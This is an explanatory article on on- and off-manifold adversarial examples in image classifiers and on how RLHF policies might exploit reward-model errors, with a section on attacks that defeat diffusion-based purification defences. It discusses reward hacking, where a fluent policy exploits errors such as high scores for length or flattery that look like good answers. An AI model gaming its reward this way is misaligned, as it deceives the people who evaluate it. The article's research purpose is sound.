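# On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples, and which of them a fluent language model policy can reach

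## What does it mean for an adversarial example to lie on or off the data manifold?

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that a machine learning model misjudges even though the input's true label or worth is clear. Researchers first studied such inputs in image classifiers. The idea also applies to language models, because developers often train them to earn high scores from a second network, and a search for high scores can find outputs that the second network misjudges. An adversarial example lies on the data manifold if the ordinary source of the data could have produced it, and off the manifold otherwise.

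The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They then changed every value by 0.007 in the direction that would increase the error. This step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and a human viewer sees no change. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures.

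Such tiny changes work because there are so many of them. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs and a step of 0.007, the output grows by 700 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, since its contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness.

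### The data manifold

A picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static. Handwritten digits fill only a small part of it, because a writer can vary the slant, stroke thickness, loop size and a few other things, but cannot set each pixel independently.

The manifold hypothesis generalises this observation. Under this hypothesis, data recorded as $p$ numbers lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface that needs only $d$ coordinates around any point, with $d$ smaller than $p$ (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*). For example, the skin of a cylinder sits in three-dimensional space, but a height and an angle are enough to locate any point on it. The data manifold is the low-dimensional set of inputs that the data-generating process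 can produce.

The manifold hypothesis is plausible but disputed for images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) repeats two textbook arguments for it: slightly changing the brightness or contrast of any natural image produces another natural image, and random pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that common image collections fit several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions better than a single one. The distinction between "on" and "off" still applies, since an input can lie on one of these manifolds or on none.

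Closeness in pixels to a real image is a poor guide to whether an input could have occurred. In EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, some background pixels are black in every image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) point out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that making one of these pixels very slightly grey produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution. The altered digit is off-manifold even though a reader would not notice the difference. A thicker pen stroke changes far more pixels but leaves the digit on the manifold, because people do write with thick pens.

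Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a similar account, comparing a classifier to a Potemkin village that is convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake at points that are improbable under the data distribution. If this account were complete, a model that received only natural inputs would be safe from adversarial examples. Whether it is complete depends on what counts as an error on natural inputs, which needs a careful definition.

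### When an altered input is really an error

An attacker who works in pixel space has a simple way to keep the true label fixed, which is to make the change too small to see. On the manifold that guarantee disappears. Moving along it means changing slant, thickness or shape, and a few such moves can turn one character into another. Stutz and colleagues therefore wrote the true label into their Definition 1. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input with label $y$, and $p$ the true distribution of the data. An altered version $\tilde{x}$ is an on-manifold adversarial example when

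$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for all } y' \neq y.$$

In words, the classifier no longer gives the altered input $\tilde{x}$ the label $y$, even though $y$ is still its most probable label under the data distribution. The definition makes sense only for inputs on the manifold, because the probability of a label given $\tilde{x}$ is undefined where the data distribution puts no probability.

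The last clause keeps a correct answer from counting as a successful attack. Suppose someone bends the strokes of a "5" little by little until the lower part closes into a loop. At some point the character becomes a "6", and a classifier that answers "6" is right. If the character is still more likely a "5" and the classifier answers "6", the classifier has made a mistake on an input that a person might have written.

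Tsipras and others argued theoretically that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on a certain artificial dataset. Stutz and colleagues objected that the attacker in this argument may change the true label, so some of its "adversarial examples" fail Definition 1, which requires the true label to stay the same. They also looked for examples on real images that satisfy the definition. A similar condition applies when a model gives a score instead of a label. If a search improves an answer and the score rises, the rise is not an error.

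### Reward models, policies and the KL penalty

Scores of this kind are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic form of RLHF in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards.

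A reward model is a network trained on human or simulated preferences to score a response to a prompt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. Their reward model gives a summary $y$ of a post $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and is trained so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts which one people choose. If one summary scores 2 points higher than the other, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers it is 88%. The score is a prediction of human judgement, learned only from the comparisons people made.

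The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and one obtains a response by sampling it piece by piece; the pieces, words or parts of words, are called tokens. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed model from which training started. To measure how far the policy has moved, developers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

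$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, one samples responses from the policy, divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. A response whose probability has doubled contributes 0.69 nats, and one that has become a thousand times more probable contributes 6.9.

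Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, steered one set of training runs towards a divergence of 8 nats from the reference policy. At that divergence, a typical response is about 3,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. Because their responses were 24 tokens long, this is a factor of only about 1.4 per token. Many small increases in token probability can therefore add up to a text that the reference policy would almost never have written.

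The usual training objective sets the reward against this divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The number $\beta$ fixes the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, and for a familiar reason: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

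Early users of the penalty explained the danger in terms of unfamiliar inputs. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty stops the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", and Stiennon and colleagues wrote that it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Both explanations resemble the manifold picture of adversarial examples, with the reward model as the classifier and the policy as the attacker. But the attacker in the panda case could reach any image by adjusting pixels directly, whereas a policy can learn only from responses it samples, and at the start of training those look like the reference policy's ordinary writing.

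### What replaces the manifold for text

Text has no exact manifold. A string of tokens cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, as a pixel's brightness nearly can, so there is no smooth surface of sentences to move along. A language model represents its tokens as lists of numbers called embeddings, and these may not form a smooth surface either. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the embeddings of four open models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and rejected the hypothesis for all four because the number of dimensions varied between tokens' neighbourhoods. They tested only single tokens, and the set of all sensible texts is a different and much larger object, so the result does not settle the geometry of whole texts, but it gives no support for applying the geometry of images directly to language.

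Probability under a language model is the usual proxy for whether a text lies on the data manifold. The model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. This proxy is workable, but people can easily confuse three properties that a text may have separately: being possible at all, being probable under a language model, and reading as fluent.

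Checking whether an input has nonzero probability cleanly separates on-manifold digit images from off-manifold ones, since an image with a grey background pixel has probability zero, but the same check can't separate strings under a language model. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, note that language models give every string a probability above zero, including ungrammatical ones. Models learn to keep a little probability on everything because the training penalty for a word that occurs is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture of mostly the true distribution of text and a small amount of probability spread almost evenly over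 the whole vocabulary. A nonsensical word may get all its probability from that second part, so being possible under the model is a much weaker condition than being possible in real writing.

High probability does not guarantee fluency either. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, and got a passage that repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. The model scored it as more probable than what people write. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, and this held for the vast majority of phrases they tried. The problem persists in newer models. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on small language models that transcribe documents, describes such loops as a failure without a single cause or a direct fix.

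Fluent text can also be improbable. The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but, at least when he coined it, was very unlikely to occur. In a plainer example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge". Their explanation is that a string's probability reflects both its grammar and the likelihood of its message, and people on Earth seldom have reason to mention several moons. Comparing probabilities is therefore informative about grammar when two sentences carry almost the same message, but is a poor guide to it when the sentences are unrelated.

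*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) confirms that probability does not reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations separate them better. The activations therefore contain information about grammaticality, but the output probabilities mix it with other factors, and the KL penalty uses only the output probabilities.

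For a policy, a fluent output is best understood as text that reads as ordinary language and has ordinary probability under the reference policy. This excludes repetitive loops with unusually high probability as well as strings with very low probability. Fluent text can still be false, unhelpful or dishonest, and it can deserve a much lower score than it receives.

### Rarer errors or different errors

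An output is an exploitable error if the reward model scores it so far above its true worth that optimisation favours it. Korbak and colleagues accept that reward models have adversarial examples and that language models trained against them can exploit these. The disagreement is about what happens when the policy stays near the reference, either because of a KL penalty or simply because it tends to sample fluent text.

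One answer is that the reward model should make fewer and smaller errors near the reference policy, where the text resembles what it was trained on. Exploitable errors may exist there too, but they would be harder for a policy to find, and it might well find real improvements first. This hope underlies the explanations of Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues.

The other answer is that fluency may rule out gibberish but leave the policy with different errors, ones that read well. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) study non-linguistic strings, which they distinguish from the readable reward model errors found in earlier work, such as high scores for excessive length or flattery. They add that a longer and more flattering response may seem more helpful even to a careful human reader. On this view, a policy confined to fluent text can exploit the reward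 model with a single habit that raises its score on most prompts. Because the result looks like a good answer, people may be slower to notice it than gibberish.

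## Do adversarial examples on the data manifold exist?

Researchers can find out whether a classifier makes errors on the data manifold only if they know where the manifold is, which requires making the data themselves. Stutz and colleagues therefore generated a dataset, FONTS, with a program that defines its manifold exactly.

Each FONTS image shows a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, after a random shift, slant, rotation and change of size. The letter, the typeface and the numbers describing these transformations form the image's latent code, $z$. A decoder function, $\mathrm{dec}$, turns this code into an image of 28 by 28 pixels. An image is on the manifold if the decoder can produce it from a valid latent code.

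### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues first attacked their classifiers in the usual way, by adjusting pixels. The attack could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It ran for up to 40 steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error.

They then measured how far each altered image $\tilde{x}$ was from the manifold. To do this, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the latent code whose image came closest to $\tilde{x}$. This closest image, $\pi(\tilde{x})$, was almost always the original image $x$, so that

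$$\|\tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x})\|_2 \approx \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 .$$

The distance to the manifold was about as large as the whole perturbation. An object that starts on a flat floor ends up as far from the floor as it has moved only if it moves straight up. So ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, as a later theory, the dimpled-manifold model, also predicts. The team got the same result on the handwritten characters of EMNIST, where they had to approximate the manifold crudely from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

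A simple argument suggests that ordinary attacks move perpendicular to the manifold. Suppose a classifier has learned its task well enough that its error is close to zero for every image on the manifold near $x$. Moving along the manifold then hardly changes the error, so the direction in which the error grows fastest must be perpendicular to the manifold. Ordinary attacks follow that direction. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, derived an extreme version for Gaussian data that vary in only some of the available dimensions. An unrestricted attack concentrates on the unused dimensions because moving in them can raise the model's loss without limit.

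Neither argument rules out errors on the manifold. They show only that an attack which follows the steepest slope will usually go somewhere else.

### Searching only on the manifold

To look for on-manifold errors, Stutz and colleagues changed the latent code instead of the pixels. Starting from the code $z$ of an image with label $y$, they looked for a change $\zeta$ that solves

$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta .$$

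Here $f$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The constraint limits the change in each latent number to $\eta$, which they set to 0.3. At each step, the attack decodes the current latent code into an image, classifies it, computes how the loss changes with each latent number, and adjusts the code to increase the loss. Every candidate image comes from the decoder, so the search cannot leave the manifold. The attack also keeps the letter fixed, so changing an image of an "A" produces another image of an "A".

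This search found errors, but they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. On FONTS, the successful changes were slants, rotations and similar transformations. On EMNIST, one change removed the tail of a handwritten "8", and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, another removed the collar of a pullover. These changes usually altered the pixels more than an ordinary attack did, but a person could describe each one. An earlier study of artificial points on two concentric spheres had also found errors on the manifold.

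Stutz and colleagues also trained the same network on between 250 and 40,000 images and tried both kinds of attack on each version. With more training images, the classifier made fewer errors on unseen test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. For one simpler type of network, the ordinary attack worked on nearly 100% of images regardless of the test error.

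From this they concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Such an input could turn up in an ordinary test set, but an attack finds it sooner than random sampling would. Their training experiments support this conclusion. Adding on-manifold adversarial examples to the training data significantly reduced test error on FONTS, especially for classifiers trained on few images. Random changes to the latent code did not have this effect.

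If reward models behave the same way, more human comparisons of ordinary responses should make errors on those responses rarer, but might not reduce errors on gibberish. That would support the hope behind the KL penalty. But policy training could still find the remaining errors, because it searches for high scores much as the latent attack searches for a high loss.

The evidence is weaker for the other image collections, because their true decoders are unknown. For each class of image, Stutz and colleagues trained a VAE-GAN, a generative network that learns to compress images into short codes and decode them into realistic images. The images such a network can produce form a learned manifold, which only approximates the real one. Some of the generated letters had irregular shapes found in no typeface. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most of the altered faces were not very realistic.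 The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was also looser on Fashion-MNIST, which the team attributed to altered images that were not close enough to real generalisation errors.

Keeping the true label fixed also required a separate generator for each class. When a single generator covered all classes, some changes turned one character into another, even when each latent number could change by at most 0.1, and those results are not adversarial examples. FONTS, which covers only ten letters, is therefore the best evidence in the paper.

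### Are errors on the manifold common or rare?

Two papers from 2022 seem to disagree about how common on-manifold adversarial errors are. Xiao and colleagues report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats report that restricting attacks to the manifold removes over 90% of adversarial errors.

Xiao and colleagues trained generative models to approximate the manifold for the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the larger photographs of ImageNet. They then attacked the latent codes, much as Stutz and colleagues had done. They tested classifiers that had standard training and classifiers that had adversarial training, in which developers add ordinary adversarial examples to the training data.

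Kindermans and Staats returned to data with a known generator. Each of their 60-by-60-pixel Squiggles images shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they analysed most, 1,200 numbers determine the curve. A program can work out the correct answer from the curve's coordinates, so they could generate unlimited labelled images. They trained a standard network on 66 million of them without repeating any.

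The table gives the accuracy of the classifiers in both papers. The last row shows Squiggles, and the rows above it show the results of Xiao and colleagues on three of their datasets. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Images and type of training | No attack | Attack on pixels | Attack on latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
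| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Squiggles, standard | 98.75% | 12.86% | 94.8% |

Xiao and colleagues' results do not fully support their general claim. With standard training, the latent attack was stronger on CIFAR-10, but the pixel attack was stronger on MNIST and slightly stronger on ImageNet. The latent attack had a large advantage only against classifiers adversarially trained on pixel attacks. Classifiers trained on latent attacks had between 0.03% and 3.21% accuracy against pixel attacks. Training against one kind of attack therefore gives little protection against the other.

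The gap between MNIST and Squiggles is harder to explain. With standard training, both classifiers were right on nearly 99% of test images, but a latent attack cut accuracy to 10.74% on MNIST and only to 94.8% on Squiggles. Because the test errors are almost equal, the link between test error and on-manifold attacks cannot explain the difference, but three choices in the experiments probably can.

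The Squiggles decoder is the program that made the data, so everything it produces is on the manifold. A trained generator also produces images that the real source would not, and a search for errors may be especially likely to find those images because the classifier wasn't trained on anything like them. Some of the errors counted as on-manifold for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may therefore be off-manifold.

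The size of the change also makes the success rates of latent and pixel attacks hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues capped the latent change at 1 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet, and chose these caps by the quality of the generated images. They did not limit the change in pixels, and a small change in the latent code can still produce a large change in the image. Kindermans and Staats could not match the two budgets either, but they tried nine caps, the largest 256 times the smallest, and reported the most damaging one. A larger cap did not always help the attack, because it changed the correct answer more often and curves that moved far enough often became easier to classify.

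The last is the true label, which Kindermans and Staats recomputed after every attack, so a classifier that followed a real change in the curve was marked correct. Xiao and colleagues used generators that took the label as an input. Such a generator has learned to draw a "4" when given that label, but no one checked whether each altered image still looked like a "4". Any that did not would count as classifier errors.

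*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls an attack consistent if it fools the classifier without changing the true label, and counts these attacks separately from those that change the label. For a linear classifier on data with a latent code, the chance that a consistent latent attack exists depends on how the classifier's weights act on the latent variables. The part of the weights that does not act on these variables cannot cause such an error, however badly the classifier performs off the manifold.

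Xiao and colleagues also ran a comparison with equal budgets. They found the directions in which CIFAR-10 images of a class vary most and least, and allowed the same amount of pixel change in each set. The attack cut a standard classifier's accuracy to 12% along the 500 directions of greatest variation and to 22% along the 500 of least variation. This is better evidence that classifiers are vulnerable along natural directions. But a flat space of 500 dimensions is a loose substitute for the manifold, since published estimates put the dimension of the similar CIFAR-100 images at around 30. Most points in such a space need not look like photographs.

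Squiggles is the more trustworthy test of how common true on-manifold errors are, because its manifold and labels are exact. But its classifier learned from 66 million correctly labeled images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet's training set contains. With about 33,000 different images, the same training setup reached only 89.35% accuracy on the test set. Human preference data for reward models are noisier and usually much scarcer than those 66 million images, so a reward model may well make more errors on ordinary inputs than this classifier did.

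### What the remaining errors look like

Kindermans and Staats also asked whether the surviving errors were serious. They measured an image's difficulty by how far its latent code had to move before the correct answer changed. If a curve almost touches itself, a small move is enough, and people find the image hard to judge too. About 6% of all test images were within the smallest measured distance of a change in the correct answer, compared with 53% of the images that the classifier got wrong without any attack.

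On-manifold adversarial errors were closer to the boundary than typical images, but further from it than the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Many looked ambiguous to people, which is why the paper calls them excusable. Errors from pixel attacks had no such pattern, and the classifier failed on curves with large, obvious loops. A few on-manifold errors were also far from the boundary, and the paper accepts that these may be truly adversarial.

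A further experiment added random noise to the training images to test whether leaving the manifold caused the pixel errors. The noise in effect thickens the manifold until it includes the slightly altered images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were again on hard images. Noise training was less effective for larger images. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the attack scaled up to match, accuracy with noise training was 88.52%, whereas the latent attack on a normally trained classifier reduced accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%.

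The comparison with reward models is imperfect. In Squiggles, an error near the boundary matters little, because the image nearly belongs to the other class. A reward model gives a score, and if the same feature of a response is slightly overestimated every time, the small errors a policy collects could add up to a large mistake in what it learns.

### Projecting inputs onto a learned manifold

If most adversarial examples lie off the manifold, an obvious defence is to move every input back onto it before classification. In 2018, Defense-GAN did this by searching a generative network's outputs for an image close to the input and passing that image to the classifier. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon defeated this kind of defence. Stutz and colleagues describe the examples from that attack as similar to their own on-manifold examples, except that Athalye and colleagues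 altered the pixels first and then projected the result onto the learned manifold. The projected image could still fool the classifier.

Kindermans and Staats think the idea behind Defense-GAN was sound and blame its failure on the quality of the learned manifold. Later defences tested this diagnosis with much better generators, such as diffusion models, which produce images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. The best-known diffusion defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the input to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a process called purification. It then classifies the result.

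In its original evaluation, DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Later estimates were mostly lower. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced accuracy to 46.88%, although *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) got 61.57% when it re-evaluated that attack. In the same 2026 paper, the accuracy of a defence based on another type of generative model fell from 54.90% to 6.08% when the attack calculated each pixel's exact effect on the final answer instead of approximating it.

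Much of the disagreement comes from the random noise in purification. An attacker who doesn't know which noise the defence will add has to find a change that works for most of the possible noise. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, removed this obstacle by using the same noise for the attack and the test. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. These drops measure how much of the protection came from the attacker having to guess the noise rather than from the purifier itself. They don't predict how often a deployed system would fail, because a real attacker could not normally know the noise.

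In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) kept the noise random but let the attacker submit the same image repeatedly. They corrected errors in earlier attack code and purified each altered image ten times. With DiffPure, the classifier labelled only 17.19% of CIFAR-10 images correctly all ten times, and a majority vote among the ten answers was correct for 39.45%. Purification gave some protection, but much less than the first reports suggested.

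### Why purification lets some errors through

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, although DiffPure's developers had described it as recovering the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purifiers rarely restore the original and more often smooth the attacker's changes or redirect them.

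The protection comes from compression. With the noise fixed, purification maps images that were close together to images that are closer still, shrinking a cluster with a radius of about 1.00 to one of 0.24. Differences that could have changed the classifier's answer become too small to matter. But the compression is uneven. Yuezhang and Wei explain it with a simplified model in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution. If the data have variance $\sigma_i^2$ in some direction, one purification step of size $h$ multiplies a perturbation in that direction by

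$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

With $h = 0.05$, a perturbation in a direction with variance 1 keeps 95% of its size after one step, and one in a direction with variance 0.1 keeps 50%. Natural images vary a lot along the manifold and very little away from it, so repeated steps remove off-manifold perturbations and largely preserve on-manifold ones. Measurements on real diffusion models followed the same pattern but did not match the Gaussian formula exactly.

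This fits the experiments on FONTS and Squiggles. A purifier removes the kind of change that causes most adversarial errors, but it doesn't fix the classifier's errors on natural-looking images. It cannot remove changes along the manifold without also erasing the differences between real images.

Kassis and colleagues offer a different explanation. The diffusion model is itself a neural network with errors, and they argue that an attacker can exploit those errors to make it produce misleading images. If so, the purified image need not be on the true manifold. Their theorem shows that an attack on the whole system acts through the diffusion model's steps, but it does not measure how natural the resulting images are. Yuezhang and Wei measured this with a standard statistical comparison. They found that purification brings attacked images, as a group, closer to clean ones, but that this closeness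 did not reliably make a defence more robust.

The clearest evidence for the view of Kassis and colleagues comes from MimicDiffusion, a defence in which a diffusion model generates the image the classifier sees entirely from noise, using the input only as a guide. Its developers reported about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Kassis and colleagues found that the attack in that evaluation had ignored the path by which the input guides the output. When they included it, majority-vote accuracy fell to between 26% and 28%. An attacker could still steer the diffusion model towards images that the classifier got wrong.

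Both explanations could be partly right, and the experiments cannot separate them because no one knows the true manifold of photographs. The difference matters for language models because a reference policy is also a learned approximation and gives some probability to text that people would never write. A policy that stays close to the reference policy could reach errors both in ordinary writing and in text that only a model would produce.

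Attacks that resemble natural variation have been especially effective. Most attacks change individual pixels sharply relative to their neighbours, and the purifier's noise easily hides these changes. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, under a limit on how different the image may look to a person. It reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on ImageNet. Part of this success may come from the new limit, which allows larger pixel changes than earlier ones did. Another reason, according to *TARO* (2026), is that these changes stay closer to the statistics of natural images, so a diffusion model has trouble recognising them as something to remove.

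*TARO* also describes a new purification method, whose best version kept 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, compared with 0.0% for standard purifiers. The method's designers ran the test themselves, using 64 images and repeating it three times. DiffPure's figure of 70.64% also came from its designers, so other groups need to attack the new method before its result can count as evidence that projection onto a learned manifold works.

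## How can errors on the manifold be rare and yet close to almost every input?

A classifier can be wrong on fewer than one in ten million ordinary inputs and still have an error close to nearly every one of them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this on artificial data whose manifold a formula describes exactly. They measured two quantities. If $E$ is the set of inputs that a model gets wrong and $p$ is the distribution of the data, these are

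$$\mu(E) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}\,[x \in E] \qquad \text{and} \qquad d(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\min_{e \in E} \|x - e\|_2\Big].$$

The error rate $\mu(E)$ is the chance that a randomly drawn input is an error, and $d(E)$ is the average distance from an input to its nearest error. A test set estimates only $\mu(E)$. Rare errors can easily be far from most inputs in two or three dimensions, but not in hundreds.

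### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each data point in the experiment is a list of 500 numbers. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and the other half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. A point that moves along its own sphere keeps its true label, so any mistake the classifier makes there is an on-manifold error.

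Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points without repeating any. They drew 10 million new points from each sphere, and the network classified all 20 million correctly. Its true error rate might have been zero or too small to produce an error in that sample.

A directed search for errors started from random points on the inner sphere. At each step, it moved the point slightly in the direction that most increased the network's loss, then rescaled the result to length 1 to keep it on the sphere. It repeated this up to 1,000 times and stopped at the first error. The errors were on average only 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the same sphere was 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much nearer to an error than to any other point in a large sample.

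Random sampling misses these errors because it rarely moves far in a direction that leads to one. A random step of length 0.18 spreads over all 500 dimensions and moves only about 0.008 in any one chosen direction, while the search moves the full 0.18 toward an error.

### How a nearly perfect model goes wrong

A simpler network in the same paper makes the cause visible. After a rotation of the input into new coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_{500}$, this network answers "outer sphere" whenever

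$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1,$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are learned weights. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the $\alpha_i$. The network is perfect exactly when every weight lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1.

After training on one million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was around $10^{-20}$. A random point has some of its length in every coordinate, so the weights that are too large offset those that are too small. A search can shift the point's length onto the few coordinates with the largest weights until the average passes 1.

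With an unlimited supply of new points, the same network learned 500 correct weights and made no errors. But when it started from a perfect setting and trained on the limited data, errors reappeared within 1,000 steps even as the average loss kept falling. This happened because training lowers the average loss, which points this rare barely affect.

A reward model could fail in the same way. If it slightly overvalues some features of a response and undervalues others, the mistakes may cancel on ordinary responses, so that its rankings look accurate. Policy training could then shift responses towards the overvalued features.

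### Why rare errors cannot stay far away

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every possible model on this task. If a model gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The term $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share $\mu$ of a normal distribution remains. The theorem itself fixes the limit only up to a constant factor, but the team checked this formula by sampling a million points and found it close.

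The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shape of a given size is most extreme in some respect. Here, the shape is the region of the sphere where errors occur, and a single round cap, like the ice around one of the Earth's poles, maximizes the average distance from points on the sphere to that region. Any other arrangement of the same size, such as scattered patches, is at least as close on average.

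In high dimensions, even the best cap is close to almost every point on the sphere. The height of a random point along any axis is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 for $n = 500$, so almost the whole surface lies near the equator. A cap that contains 1% of the surface starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it.

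Making errors rarer raises the limit on this distance very slowly. Cutting the error rate 100,000-fold, from 1% to one in ten million, only a little more than doubles the limit, to about 0.23. At a rate of $10^{-20}$ it is still 0.41. The first network's distance of 0.18 is within the limit for one in ten million. The team also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the theoretical maximum. On these spheres, then, only a much lower error rate would have moved the errors appreciably further away.

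Random sampling and directed search can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a region is safe. Checking a reward model on random responses from the reference policy estimates something like $\mu(E)$, but it is a poor guide to what a policy will find in training, because training is a directed search. Distance has no exact counterpart here. Training changes the probabilities of texts rather than moving the policy through a space of them, and the KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats, needed to make a rare output common grows with the logarithm of its rarity.

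### Where the spheres stop being a guide

The result depends on the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on spheres in 10 to 100 dimensions, and below 100 their search found no errors, though it may have missed some. At 100 dimensions the average distance from an input to the nearest error found was about 0.7, and at 500 it was 0.18.

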